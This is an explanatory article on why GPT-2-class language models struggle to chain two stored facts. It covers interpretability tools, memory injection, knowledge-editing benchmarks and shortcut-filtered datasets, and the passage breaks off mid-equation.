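# Multi-hop reasoning failures in GPT-2-class language models and what they show about latent reasoning

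## The task of chaining facts inside a small language model

Multi-hop reasoning means answering a question by using one fact to find another. For example, a language model given the prompt "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of" should continue it with "Australia". Reaching that answer by reasoning takes two retrievals, called hops. The first identifies the reef system as the Great Barrier Reef, and the second uses that name to find the country off whose coast the reef lies. The Great Barrier Reef is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the two hops but does not appear in the prompt.

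Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023) used this prompt in *Memory Injections* to study GPT-2, a family of small language models from OpenAI. They report that the model answers correctly when the prompt names the reef, and that it completes "the largest coral reef" with "the Great Barrier Reef". It therefore has both facts but fails to combine them. They hypothesize that the model never retrieves the bridge entity while processing the combined prompt. Consistent with this, adding the reef's name to the model's internal activity partway through raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%.

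Researchers usually write a single stored relation, or atomic fact, as a triple: (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula). Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, treat the relation as a function from one entity to another, so that a two-hop question has the form

$$e_3 = r_2(r_1(e_1)).$$

In their example "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", $e_1$ is the song, $r_1$ is "singer", the bridge entity $e_2$ is Stevie Wonder, $r_2$ is "mother" and the answer $e_3$ is Lula. This notation describes the question. Whether a model identifies the singer before the mother has to be tested, because a correct answer alone doesn't show that it did.

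### One forward pass through GPT-2

GPT-2 is a decoder-only transformer, a neural network that takes text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output.

The pass begins with a table lookup. An embedding matrix holds one vector per token, 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. From there on, every position carries a running vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. In the notation of Sakarvadia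 and colleagues, layer $\ell$ updates the stream $R$ by

$$R^{\ell} = R^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell},$$

where $a^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m^{\ell}$ the output of its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP.

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. Each head computes a set of weights over the current position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of what their streams contain, and adds a transformed version of that mix to the current stream. A mask blocks all later positions, so information travels only from left to right. The MLP then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix:

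$$m^{\ell} = W_F\,\sigma\big(W_I(a^{\ell} + R^{\ell-1})\big).$$

Researchers disagree about which of these parts retrieves a fact such as the reef's location. Some treat MLP layers as key-value stores, while Sakarvadia and colleagues argue that attention heads retrieve the information that matters for the prediction.

After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at each position into 50,257 scores, called logits, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities. The prediction for the next word comes from the last position, which in the coral reef prompt is the final "of".

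### Sizes, and why the counts disagree

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes GPT-2 models trained in four sizes. OpenAI later corrected an error in the paper's parameter counts. The last column below adds a second copy of the vocabulary matrix to each corrected count.

| Model | Layers | Width of the residual stream | Parameters, 2019 paper | Parameters, corrected | With a separate output matrix |
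|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12 | 768 | 117M | 124M | 163M |
| Medium | 24 | 1,024 | 345M | 355M | 406M |
| Large | 36 | 1,280 | 762M | 774M | 838M |
| XL | 48 | 1,600 | 1,542M | 1,558M | 1,638M |

The last two columns differ because one counts a shared matrix once and the other counts it twice. GPT-2 uses this matrix to turn tokens into vectors and, transposed, to turn vectors into scores. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists this sharing as the default. In the small model, the matrix has 50,257 × 768 entries, about 38.6 million. Giles Thomas's online *GPT-2 Parameter Counter* counts it once and gives a total of 124,439,808 parameters, including 28.3 million in attention and 56.7 million in the MLPs. Counting the output matrix separately gives 163 million, which explains why Sakarvadia and colleagues put the small model at about 160 million and the large one at about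 840 million. The demonstration notebook for TransformerLens, the software library Sakarvadia and colleagues used, lists GPT-2 small at 80 million parameters, which is close to the 85 million in attention and the MLPs alone.

These numbers all describe the same network. Layers and width are the safer basis for comparison, especially with models that have a vocabulary of a few hundred invented symbols and therefore a tiny embedding matrix.

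A GPT-2-class model is a decoder-only transformer with GPT-2's design and roughly its size, from about 100 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It may use OpenAI's pretrained weights, or researchers may have trained it from scratch on their own data, and the two cases support different conclusions. OpenAI trained its versions on about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages, excluding Wikipedia. When pretrained GPT-2 fails questions built from Wikipedia-style data, it may simply lack the atomic facts. When researchers train a model from scratch, they know every fact in the training data.

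### Why depth matters

The layers run once, in a fixed order, and each has its own weights. The second lookup takes the bridge entity as input, so it has to happen in a layer after the one that finishes the first lookup.

Suppose GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, has identified "the largest coral reef system in the world" as the Great Barrier Reef by layer 8. If the weights that connect the reef with Australia are in layer 5, they have already run on a vector that did not yet contain the reef's identity. A single-hop prompt avoids this problem because it names the reef, so layer 5 can use the name. A model can therefore answer both single-hop questions and still be unable to chain the two facts. To chain them, it must either store the second fact in its upper layers as well or identify the bridge entity, here the reef, early enough to use the copy it has. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*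 (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) summarises earlier work on small transformers that learned to chain facts by finding the bridge entity in the lower layers and using it in the upper layers to retrieve the answer.

The description of the reef is complete only at the word "world", and the model makes its prediction six words later. An attention head must carry either the identity of the reef or facts about it across that distance, and this must also happen in a layer after the first lookup. Because the left-to-right mask prevents later words from influencing earlier ones, the vector at "world" is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the reef's coast or its length. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", however, the second relation, "mother", appears before the description of the singer, so the model can take it into account while identifying the singer.

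### Three ways to carry the intermediate result

The limit on depth applies most directly to implicit reasoning, in which the model works out the answer within the ordinary forward pass, without extra steps before the answer. GPT-2 small has to do any implicit reasoning about the coral reef prompt within its 12 layers.

With chain of thought, a model avoids the limit by writing out the intermediate step. It first produces "The largest coral reef system in the world is the Great Barrier Reef", and those words become part of its input. The name now enters at the first layer, so every layer can use it, and only one hop remains. A person can also inspect the written step.

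Continuous thoughts lie between these two. A continuous thought is a hidden state, the vector at the last position after the final layers, that the model takes as its next input instead of a written token's embedding. Each thought gives the model another pass through all its layers, as a written word would, but the model does not have to choose one of 50,257 tokens and produces no readable text. GPT-2 was not pretrained with its own hidden states as inputs, so researchers have to train it to use them.

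Latent reasoning is any reasoning whose steps the model does not write out, including implicit reasoning and continuous thoughts. Researchers use the term more loosely. For example, what Yang and colleagues call "latent multi-hop reasoning" is specifically implicit reasoning.

### Four kinds of shortcut

A model may also output "Australia" without ever identifying the Great Barrier Reef. It can do this through a shortcut, which is a route to the answer that skips the intermediate result and works only on some inputs. There are at least four quite different kinds of shortcut.

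A model can answer a multi-hop prompt through an association between subject and answer, without chaining the facts. Text about coral reefs often mentions Australia, so a model that has learned this co-occurrence can complete a prompt whose answer is "Australia" from the words "coral reef" alone. The same association would wrongly give "Australia" for the largest reef in the Caribbean.

A model can also guess the answer from the relation and ignore the subject. Sakarvadia and colleagues include the prompt "The country of citizenship of the director of Lilli's Marriage is", whose answer is "Dutch". The words "country of citizenship" restrict the answer to a nationality. A model that always gives the most common nationality among film directors will answer a good share of such questions correctly.

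A model can also answer from a memorised composite fact. Many web pages presumably state that the first president of the United States fought in the Revolutionary War, and a model can store that sentence as one fact without using George Washington as an intermediate step. Unlike a loose association, a memorised answer depends on the whole question, and rewording the question may not reveal the memorisation, but changing the underlying facts would. Yang and colleagues point out that if models recall complex facts instead of inferring them, correcting a base fact inside the model will leave the composite answers unchanged.

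The last kind occurs in arithmetic, where a hop is a calculation step. Given x = 5, y = x + 3 and z = y − 2, a model can find z without working out y by summing the signed numbers, 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. This shortcut is valid as long as every step adds a number to the previous result or subtracts one from it. If the last step is instead z = 10 − y, the correct answer is 2, but summing the signed numbers gives 18.

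These routes can operate together, and alongside real chaining. Yang and colleagues expect a model's prediction to aggregate several pathways, from matching co-occurring words to multi-hop reasoning. The answer to a single prompt can therefore depend on both a shortcut and the bridge entity.

### Controlling what the model has seen

No one can reliably check whether pretrained GPT-2 has memorized a composite answer. Training a model from scratch on invented facts removes much of this uncertainty, because the experimenter decides which combinations appear in training. Venuto and Venuto illustrate the design with (Barack, wife, Michelle) and (Michelle, born in, 1964), from which a model should infer the birth year of Barack's wife. The training set contains every atomic fact, plus two-hop examples built from only some of them. Facts used in the two-hop training examples are called in-distribution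 (95% in their data), and facts that appear only on their own are called out-of-distribution (5%).

A test on in-distribution facts uses new combinations of facts that the model has already practised combining. A test on out-of-distribution facts is harder because the model has learned each fact but has never had to chain it. In studies of arithmetic, "in-distribution" instead means that a problem is as long as those in training, and "out-of-distribution" means that it is longer.

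Small language models sometimes fit the training set but show little ability to chain facts in new combinations until training has continued far past that point. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking. A model that fails early in training may therefore still succeed later.

### The compositionality gap

Raw accuracy on two-hop questions mixes ignorance of the facts with failure to combine them. The compositionality gap, a term that Venuto and Venuto trace to Press and colleagues (2023), separates the two by looking only at questions whose single hops the model answers correctly. Let $S$ be the set of those questions, and $C$ the subset of $S$ on which the model also gets the two-hop answer right. Then

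$$\text{compositionality gap} = \frac{|S| - |C|}{|S|} = 1 - \frac{|C|}{|S|}.$$

Suppose a model answers both single hops correctly for 200 of 1,000 two-hop questions, and also gets the two-hop answer right for 50 of those 200. Its gap is 150/200, or 75%. If a larger model answers both single hops correctly for 400 of the questions and gets the two-hop answer right for 100 of those 400, its two-hop successes have doubled because it has learned more facts, but its gap is still 75%, so it is no better at chaining them.

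The measure does not detect shortcuts. Some of the 50 successes may be lucky guesses or memorised composites, and each such success makes the gap understate the model's failure to chain facts. Suppose the first model also correctly answers 30 of the other 800 questions, where it missed at least one of the single hops. The formula excludes those 30 answers, but they are a reason to suspect that some of the 50 also came from shortcuts.

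### Three tools for looking inside

The logit lens reads an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one. It takes the vector at some layer, normalises it and multiplies it by the model's own output matrix, which gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary. Applied at the word "world" in the coral reef prompt, it might show "Great" rising toward the top in the middle layers. Yang and colleagues turn this into a score for how strongly layer $\ell$ recalls the bridge entity:

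$$\text{EntRec}^{\ell} = \log \operatorname{softmax}\big(\operatorname{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})\,W_U\big)_{\text{first token of } e_2},$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the vector at the end of the description and $W_U$ the output matrix. The score sees only the first token of the name, and "Great" also begins Great Britain. The method further assumes that middle layers encode things in the same way as the last one. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this assumption fails badly for some models, among them BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Their alternative, the tuned lens, learns a separate correction for each layer.

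A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from a model's internal activity. To look for bridge entities, they would run the model on many prompts with known bridges, save the vector at the end of each description in, say, layer 6, and train a probe to predict the bridge from that vector. They would then measure its accuracy on prompts it was not trained on. Probes are often linear because networks may represent a property as a direction in the space of activations, which a simple projection can recover. Neel Nanda sets out this idea in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. A probe can find information that the logit lens misses, because it does not depend on the output matrix. However, it needs labelled examples, and its success shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

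Activation patching tests more directly whether the model uses a piece of information, by changing the model's state in the middle of a run. Nanda's glossary describes the basic operation, in which one runs the network until it has computed an activation, replaces that activation, and lets the run continue. In patching, the replacement comes from a run on a different prompt. For example, one could save the layer-6 vector at "world" from "The tallest building in the world is in the city of", whose answer is Dubai, and insert it at the same place in "The biggest church in the world is in the city of", whose answer is Rome. If the swap raises the probability of Dubai and lowers that of Rome, the vector carries something that the later layers use to choose the city. This could be the identity of the bridge entity, the Burj Khalifa, or a direct association with Dubai. Repeating the swap at every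 layer and position shows where the relevant information sits as the pass proceeds.

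## Pretrained GPT-2 on two-hop questions

The coral reef prompt is from one of 106 prompt pairs that Sakarvadia and colleagues wrote by hand to compare one-hop and two-hop prompts. Both prompts in a pair have the same answer, but one names the subject ("St. Peter's Basilica is in the city of") and the other describes it ("The biggest church in the world is in the city of"). Two outside reviewers checked the pairs for grammar and accuracy. The researchers also generated 1,000 pairs by putting linked facts from 2WikiMultiHop, a public dataset of multi-hop questions, into fixed templates. These prompts are less grammatical and often concern obscure subjects, such as the employer of the director of *Academy of Doom*. The researchers ran both sets through OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large and recorded the probability of the expected next token.

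### One hop against two

The table gives the mean probability and mean surprisal of the answer. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability, so it is higher when the answer is less likely.

| Prompts | Model | Probability, one hop | Probability, two hops | Surprisal, one hop | Surprisal, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written (106) | Small | 0.157 | 0.087 | 4.21 | 4.91 |
| Hand-written (106) | Large | 0.28 | 0.157 | 2.90 | 3.97 |
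| Generated (1,000) | Small | 0.0007 | 0.00086 | 9.80 | 9.64 |
| Generated (1,000) | Large | 0.0023 | 0.002 | 8.71 | 8.57 |

On the hand-written prompts, describing the subject instead of naming it lowers the mean probability of the answer by about 44% in both models. GPT-2 large has three times as many layers as GPT-2 small, but its two-hop probability only matches the small model's one-hop probability. Mean surprisal gives less weight than mean probability to a few prompts with very probable answers. The probability equivalent to the mean surprisal falls from 1.5% to 0.7% in the small model and from 5.5% to 1.9% in the large one, so by this measure the larger model loses more from the extra hop.

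These averages don't measure a compositionality gap, because they cover all 106 pairs, including any where the model doesn't know the single-hop fact, and they record a probability rather than whether the model ranked the answer first. Some of the two-hop prompts also allow a shortcut. The answer to "The first president of South Africa brought an end to" is "Apartheid", which the model could predict from the words "South Africa" without identifying Nelson Mandela. The drop on the hand-written set is good evidence that GPT-2 does worse when a prompt leaves out the name, but not all of the remaining 0.087 comes from successful chaining.

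The generated set provides much less evidence about chaining. GPT-2 small gives the single-hop answer a mean probability of 0.0007 and the two-hop answer 0.00086, so it does slightly better on the supposedly harder prompts. Its surprisal of 9.80 on the single-hop answer corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 18,000, which is less than three times the 1 in 50,257 chance of picking the right token at random from the vocabulary. The model has almost no knowledge here to chain, so its low two-hop score cannot be attributed specifically to a failure to combine facts.

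The templates may partly explain the low single-hop baseline. The expected answer to "The employer of Chip Gubera is" is "University of Missouri", but ordinary English would put "the" before "University", so even a model that had learned the fact would give "University" a low probability. Whatever the cause, the baseline is too low to measure a drop from.

When the prompt states the facts, a model doesn't have to recall them from training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that even then, no model it tested reliably beat guessing on a simple two-hop question about birth years. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on up to a trillion tokens.

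### What the attention heads put out

Sakarvadia and colleagues suspected that attention heads fail to retrieve the bridge entity. To look for this, they applied the logit lens to single heads. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, with output $h^{\ell,j}$, they computed

$$\text{vocab}^{\ell,j} = \operatorname{softmax}\big(h^{\ell,j}\,W_U\big)$$

at the last position, where $W_U$ is the output matrix, and listed the highest-ranked words.

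For "Russia is mostly located on the continent of", the list for head 8 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small includes "Moscow", "Kremlin", "Putin" and "Siberia". When "The largest country in the world" replaces "Russia", the same head's list consists of punctuation and words like "the" and "and". Head 0 in layer 10 loses less. Given "John F Kennedy was assassinated by a person named", it ranks "Kennedy" and "JFK" at the top and "Oswald" eighth. When "The 35th president of the United States" replaces the name, the list fills with words about assassination and "Oswald" disappears, but "JFK" remains in fifteenth place. So the first hop has left some trace in that head, which is some evidence against the idea that the model never retrieves the bridge entity.

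Copying could also explain part of the contrast more simply, because the one-hop prompt contains the word "Kennedy" and a head can copy a word from the prompt without retrieving anything about it. Copying can't explain "Moscow" or "Putin", which do not appear in the Russia prompt. But the paper gives these lists as examples and doesn't report how often the pattern holds across heads and prompts.

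### Injecting the bridge entity

The researchers tested their explanation causally by supplying the missing name themselves. They call the name a memory and the three-step procedure memory injection.

1. Split the name, for example "The Great Barrier Reef", into tokens $t_0, \dots, t_q$. Represent each token as a vector $b_i$ that has one entry per vocabulary item, with a 1 at that token's place and 0 elsewhere, and add these vectors together: $B = \sum_i b_i$.
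2. Multiply the result by the transposed output matrix, which turns it into a vector as wide as the residual stream: $B^* = B\,W_U^{\top}$.
3. Choose a layer $\ell$ and a strength $\tau$, and add the vector to that layer's attention output during the forward pass:

$$a^{\ell} = \sum_{j=1}^{H} h^{\ell,j} + \tau B^*,$$

where $H$ is the number of heads in the layer.

The rest of the pass runs normally, and the model's weights do not change. The injected vector is a plain sum, so it does not encode word order, and "The" counts as much as "Reef".

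In memory injection, the experimenter has to know the bridge entity and so does the first hop for the model. At best, the method can show that the second hop works once the first is done. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) applies back-patching to larger models. Back-patching doesn't require the experimenter to know the bridge entity, because it reuses a state that the model has computed.

Sakarvadia and colleagues tried injections at every layer, with strengths from 1 to 15, and measured the percentage change in the probability of the correct answer. As a control, they took the 40 most common adjectives, adverbs, conjunctions, nouns and verbs, and the 40 most common words overall. They injected each word separately at the layer and strength that had worked best for the bridge entity.

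| Model | Prompts | Best layer | Best strength $\tau$ | Change with bridge entity | Change with common words, by word type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Hand-written | 7 | 3 | +45% | −7.6% to −6.0% |
| Small | Generated | 6 | 5 | +424% | −17.1% to +1.6% |
| Large | Hand-written | 14 | 10 | +68% | −9.8% to −4.4% |
| Large | Generated | 8 | 9 | +204% | +3.5% to +17.6% |

The bridge entity beats the common words by a wide margin in every row, so the gains depend on more than just disturbing that layer. The last row is odd because, in GPT-2 large, every type of irrelevant word also made the generated set's answers more likely. The researchers found the same tendency when they tested random words across all layers and strengths. The average effect was mostly negative on the hand-written prompts but sometimes positive on the generated ones. They attribute this to the difficulty of the generated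 set. When the correct answer starts out ranked near the bottom of the vocabulary, almost any change to the scores can make it more likely.

### How much the answers improve

A gain of 424% is relative to a very small starting value. A generated prompt that started at the set's mean of 0.00086 and gained 424% would reach about 0.0045, which is still less than half a percent. On the hand-written set, a 45% gain would take GPT-2 small from 0.087 to 0.126, while the model reaches 0.157 when the prompt names the subject.

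Averaging percentage changes makes this worse. Suppose one answer rises from 0.001% to 0.006% and another falls from 60% to 30%. The average change is +225%, although the model has become much worse at the only question it could answer. The researchers also left out prompts more than two standard deviations from the mean. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so the dropped prompts were probably mostly very large gains, and leaving them out more likely lowered the averages than raised them. However, the researchers picked the best of 180 combinations of layer and strength for GPT-2 small, and of 540 for GPT-2 large, and reported the gain on the same prompts they used to pick it.

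Individual prompts give a clearer picture. Sakarvadia and colleagues list four from GPT-2 small, with injection at layer 9 and a strength of 4.

| Injected name | Prompt | Before | After | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thor | The God of Thunder is the son of | 0.84% | 3.37% | Odin |
| Abraham Lincoln | The first president to be assassinated succeeded in abolishing | 30.46% | 63.09% | slavery |
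| Bill Gates | The founder of Microsoft was born in the city of | 1.55% | 2.44% | Seattle |
| Mount Everest | The highest peak in the world is located in the | 3.40% | 22.58% | Himalayan |

The probability of "Odin" quadruples but stays below 4%. Only "slavery" ends above 50%, which guarantees that it is the model's first choice. It also started with by far the highest probability, probably because of a shortcut in which the word "abolishing" suggests "slavery" regardless of who the president was.

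### Repair or association

Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that failure to recall the intermediate information is a key reason language models do worse on multi-hop prompts. If they are right, injecting "Thor" supplies the missing information, and the later layers then look up Thor's father. The researchers expect that developers could use the method to keep models up to date with less retraining, and perhaps to correct outdated information or reduce bias.

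The gains would look much the same if the second hop never happened. "Thor" and "Odin" occur together in many texts, and adding one to the model's activity could make the other more likely whatever the question. Part of this effect follows from the construction of the injected vector. Write $u_y$ for the column of the output matrix that belongs to token $y$. Some of the injected vector travels along the residual stream to the end of the network without passing through any later layer. Leaving aside the final normalisation, this part changes the score of $y$ by

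$$\Delta_y = \tau \sum_i u_{t_i} \cdot u_y.$$

This expression does not depend on the question. Words that appear in similar contexts often have similar output vectors. If the vectors for "Thor" and "Odin" are similar, the score of "Odin" rises whether the prompt asks for Thor's father or his weapon.

This direct effect is the same size from every layer, but the injection worked best in the middle of GPT-2 small and in the first half of GPT-2 large. The direct effect therefore can't fully explain the result, and later layers must also use the injected name. They might look up Thor's father, which would be chaining, or they might retrieve everything connected with Thor, including Odin, which would not.

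The common-word controls do not separate the two explanations, since "and" or "time" has no special connection with Odin under either one. They also aren't matched for size, because the injected names average about three tokens on the hand-written set and five on the generated set, while each control is a single common word. A better control would inject a different name that is also closely associated with Odin, such as "Loki". Another would keep "Thor" but ask what weapon the God of Thunder carries. If the injection repairs the second hop, the name of the hammer should become more likely and "Odin" should not.

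In *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) came close to running this second control, but on LLaMA-2-7B and OpenAlpaca-3B instead of GPT-2. They tested two-hop questions that the models got wrong despite answering both single hops correctly, so missing knowledge probably doesn't explain the failures. In LLaMA-2-7B, memory injection raised the probability of the correct answer by 221% on average. It raised the probability of that same answer by 2,672% on unrelated two-hop questions, where the answer was wrong. For OpenAlpaca-3B, the increases were 98% and 293%.

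These percentages have the same weakness as the original ones, because in LLaMA-2-7B the answer started at only 0.3% on the unrelated questions, against 3.2% on the intended ones. Their direction still matters, because an injection that only repaired the second hop should not make the answer to a different question more probable. Li and colleagues also used a more reliable measure, how often the correct answer was more probable than the model's original wrong answer. The injection raised that share from 59.5% to 63.0% in LLaMA-2-7B and from 58.0% to 58.7% in OpenAlpaca-3B. It also made the original wrong answers more probable.

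There is some evidence that the injection does repair the chain. Li and colleagues tried questions with the same first hop but a different second one. For example, after "The country that the creator of C. Auguste Dupin belongs to is", they asked which city Dupin's creator died in. The bridge entity, Edgar Allan Poe, is the same, so a repaired chain should help with the second question too. The injection raised the correct answers to such questions by 32% in LLaMA-2-7B and 75% in OpenAlpaca-3B. But a general association with Poe would also favour the city where he died, so this result fits both accounts.

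Li and colleagues used memory injection as a comparison for their own editing method, so they had less reason to optimize it. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment on GPT-2. The injection results show that the bridge entity's name is useful to GPT-2 in a way that common words are not, but they do not establish that the model uses the name to carry out the second hop.

Sakarvadia and colleagues acknowledge several other limits, but not this one. Their hand-written dataset is small and covers only a fraction of possible question types. They studied only two models. They also used the output matrix both to read the attention heads and to encode the memories, although training fits that matrix to the final layer, not the intermediate ones.

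### The 2024 thesis

*Towards Interpreting Language Models* (Sakarvadia, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, reproduces the study and extends it to GPT-2 XL and four non-OpenAI models (three sizes of GPT-Neo and the larger GPT-J). It also compares three ways of encoding the injected name. The original method uses the output matrix, the second uses the embedding matrix, and the third uses the hidden state produced by running the name through the model's own layers up to the point of injection.

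GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so the first two methods should be identical, but they differ because TransformerLens adjusts the output copy when it loads a model. With the best layer and strength for each combination of model and dataset, the average gains were 182% for the output matrix, 228% for the embedding matrix and 882% for the model's own layers. The third method takes about 1.7 billion arithmetic operations per name, compared with about 7,400 for the others.

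The 882% gain is the largest in this line of work, but it is weaker evidence for a repaired second hop than its size suggests. When the lower layers process "Thor" on its own, they may already retrieve facts about him, possibly including his father. The injected state could then already contain the answer, leaving the model less to look up. The thesis does not include the most helpful control, which would inject another named entity in place of the correct one.

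Sakarvadia also built Attention Lens to address the acknowledged problem with the output matrix. The tool learns a separate translation into vocabulary words for each attention head. The thesis trains 144 lenses, one for every head in GPT-2 small, to match the model's own final prediction. Each lens has about 38 million parameters, so the set has about 5.5 billion, more than 30 times as many as GPT-2 small. Sakarvadia applied the tool to "The first Black president of the United States was a member of the", which GPT-2 small continues with "Ku Klux Klan". For head 8 in layer 9, the lens listed "Confederacy" and "Confederate" among its top 50 words. Sakarvadia treats this as preliminary evidence that the lenses could help locate bias and leaves a quantitative test of them to future work. However, because each lens is trained to predict the model's final output, it may display words that the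 head itself did not contribute.

### Changing a fact inside GPT-2 XL

A different experiment on OpenAI's GPT-2 weights changes a stored fact and tests whether the answers to two-hop questions that rely on it also change. They should change if the model chains facts instead of recalling memorised answers.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits for this purpose and ran it on several models, including GPT-2 XL. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. Some questions use the edited fact as the first hop, such as one about the profession of Prince's sibling. Others use it as the second hop, such as one about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince). The researchers counted only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly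 before the edit. For GPT-2 XL, this left 71% of the questions about popular subjects but only 33% of those about randomly chosen ones, another sign of how many facts this model lacks.

The table compares three editing methods by how often GPT-2 XL gave the updated two-hop answer after each edit, averaged over recent, random and popular facts. ROME makes a small, targeted change to the weights of an MLP layer, MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, and MEND trains a second network to compute the weight changes.

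| Editing method | Edited fact is the first hop | Edited fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.9% | 37.7% |
| MEMIT | 35.3% | 39.1% |
| MEND | 17.0% | 13.6% |

After edits with ROME and MEMIT, more than a third of the answers changed to the ones the new fact implies. Memorised answers to the full two-hop questions would not change this way, so this is some of the better evidence that pretrained GPT-2 sometimes uses one stored fact to reach another. However, the scoring was generous. An answer counted as correct if any version of the expected name appeared in the model's output of up to 20 tokens, so the model could match common professions or countries by chance.

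The failures are harder to interpret. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 questions of all types, not only two-hop ones, that GPT-2 XL got wrong after a ROME edit. The model kept its old answer in 27% of them, as expected if it had memorised the answer. In 31% it wrote something like "unknown", and in the remaining 42% it gave a wrong name or unrelated text. Those last cases suggest that the edit often damaged what the model knew instead of leaving it unchanged. An edit can also fail on a model that does chain facts, because the model may keep a second copy of the fact in its upper layers for the second hop. Changing only the lower copy then corrects the single-hop answer but not the two-hop answer.

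## What changes in larger pretrained models, and how much of it is shortcut

The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters. The largest GPT-3, which OpenAI released a year later, has 175 billion, so researchers had an early chance to test whether size alone enables a model to chain facts. Press and colleagues (2023) tested this with two-hop questions about celebrities, such as the calling code of the country where a singer was born. Larger models knew more of the single facts and answered more of the two-hop questions, but models of every size still missed about 40% of the two-hop questions whose single hops they answered correctly. Yang and colleagues summarise that this compositionality gap does not shrink as models grow because single-hop performance improves faster than multi-hop performance.

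Chaining could have improved with model size even though the gap stayed constant. The gap is measured only on questions whose single hops a model can answer, so a larger model is tested on more questions. The added questions probably concern more obscure facts, which may be harder to chain. A larger model could therefore do better than the smaller model on the questions they share, do badly on the added ones, and end up with the same gap. A fair comparison would need a fixed set of questions whose single hops every model can answer.

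### How co-occurrence inflates the score

The true gap may also be larger than 40%. Press and colleagues tried to combine facts that documents rarely state together, so that models could not have memorised the answers. But *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) found that about 85% of their test set was still prone to shortcuts.

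In one of their examples, the model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could recall the year and then the host, but it could also skip the year and answer with the country it associates with Johansson, because many documents mention both her and the United States. For an American actor born in 1980, when Moscow hosted the Games, the same association would give the wrong answer.

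Such associations can change a score considerably. Suppose a model knows both hops of 100 questions and chains 20% of them. In half of the questions, the subject and the answer often occur together in the training data, and the model correctly guesses half of those it can't chain. It then gets 30 of these 50 questions right and 10 of the other 50, for a total of 40. Its measured gap is 60%, although it fails to chain 80% of the questions. Larger models also memorise more associations, so a two-hop score can rise with size even if chaining doesn't improve.

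Yang, Kassner and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES to remove these routes. They chose types of question in which the subject and the answer seldom appear in the same text. They then searched large public collections of training text and dropped questions whose subject and answer appeared together. They used public text as a stand-in because the developers of many of the tested models do not publish their training data. They also removed questions that a model could guess from part of the prompt, or from overlapping names, as when a university's name contains the name of its city.

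Their main measure, latent composability, is one minus the compositionality gap. They computed it after removing likely shortcuts and without letting the models write out any steps. The best models reached about 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year, as in the Johansson question. The models did much better when they could write out the intermediate answer, so Yang, Kassner and colleagues conclude that a large difference remains between reasoning latently and reasoning in text.

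The 80% figure is strong evidence that large models can chain some stored facts within an ordinary forward pass. It also shows that a single gap for a whole dataset can mislead, because the result depends heavily on how many questions go through a country and how many through a year. The difference may arise because texts often state facts with a country as the subject, such as its capital, anthem or president, but less often with a year as the subject. A model may therefore have little practice in starting a lookup from a year.

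The filtering can leave some shortcuts in place, because a search of public text can miss documents in a company's private training data and subjects that appear under another name. Removing every pair that occurs together also leaves subjects that are more obscure. A model may answer single-hop questions about them correctly but recall them only weakly or late in the forward pass, so results on SOCRATES could understate how well it chains familiar facts.

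### The first hop improves with size, the second does not

Accuracy alone doesn't show which hop fails. Yang and colleagues looked for evidence of each hop separately inside Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, built from the public database Wikidata.

The first-hop test uses a logit-lens score to measure how strongly a layer recalls the bridge entity. It compares the score for Stevie Wonder at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" with his score at the end of a phrase that does not refer to him, made by changing either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model ignored what the phrase refers to, the correct phrase would give the higher score about half the time.

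For the second hop, they tested whether recalling Stevie Wonder more strongly would bring the model's prediction for the two-hop prompt closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured the similarity of the two predictions, $p_{2H}$ and $p_{1H}$, with a consistency score:

$$\text{CnstScore} = -\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_{2H}, p_{1H}) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_{1H}, p_{2H}),$$

where $H$ is cross-entropy, which is lower when two distributions agree. They then nudged the hidden state $x^{\ell}$ at the end of the description in the direction that most increases recall of the bridge entity:

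$$\hat{x}^{\ell}(\alpha) = x^{\ell} + \alpha\,\nabla_{x^{\ell}}\,\text{EntRec}(x^{\ell}).$$

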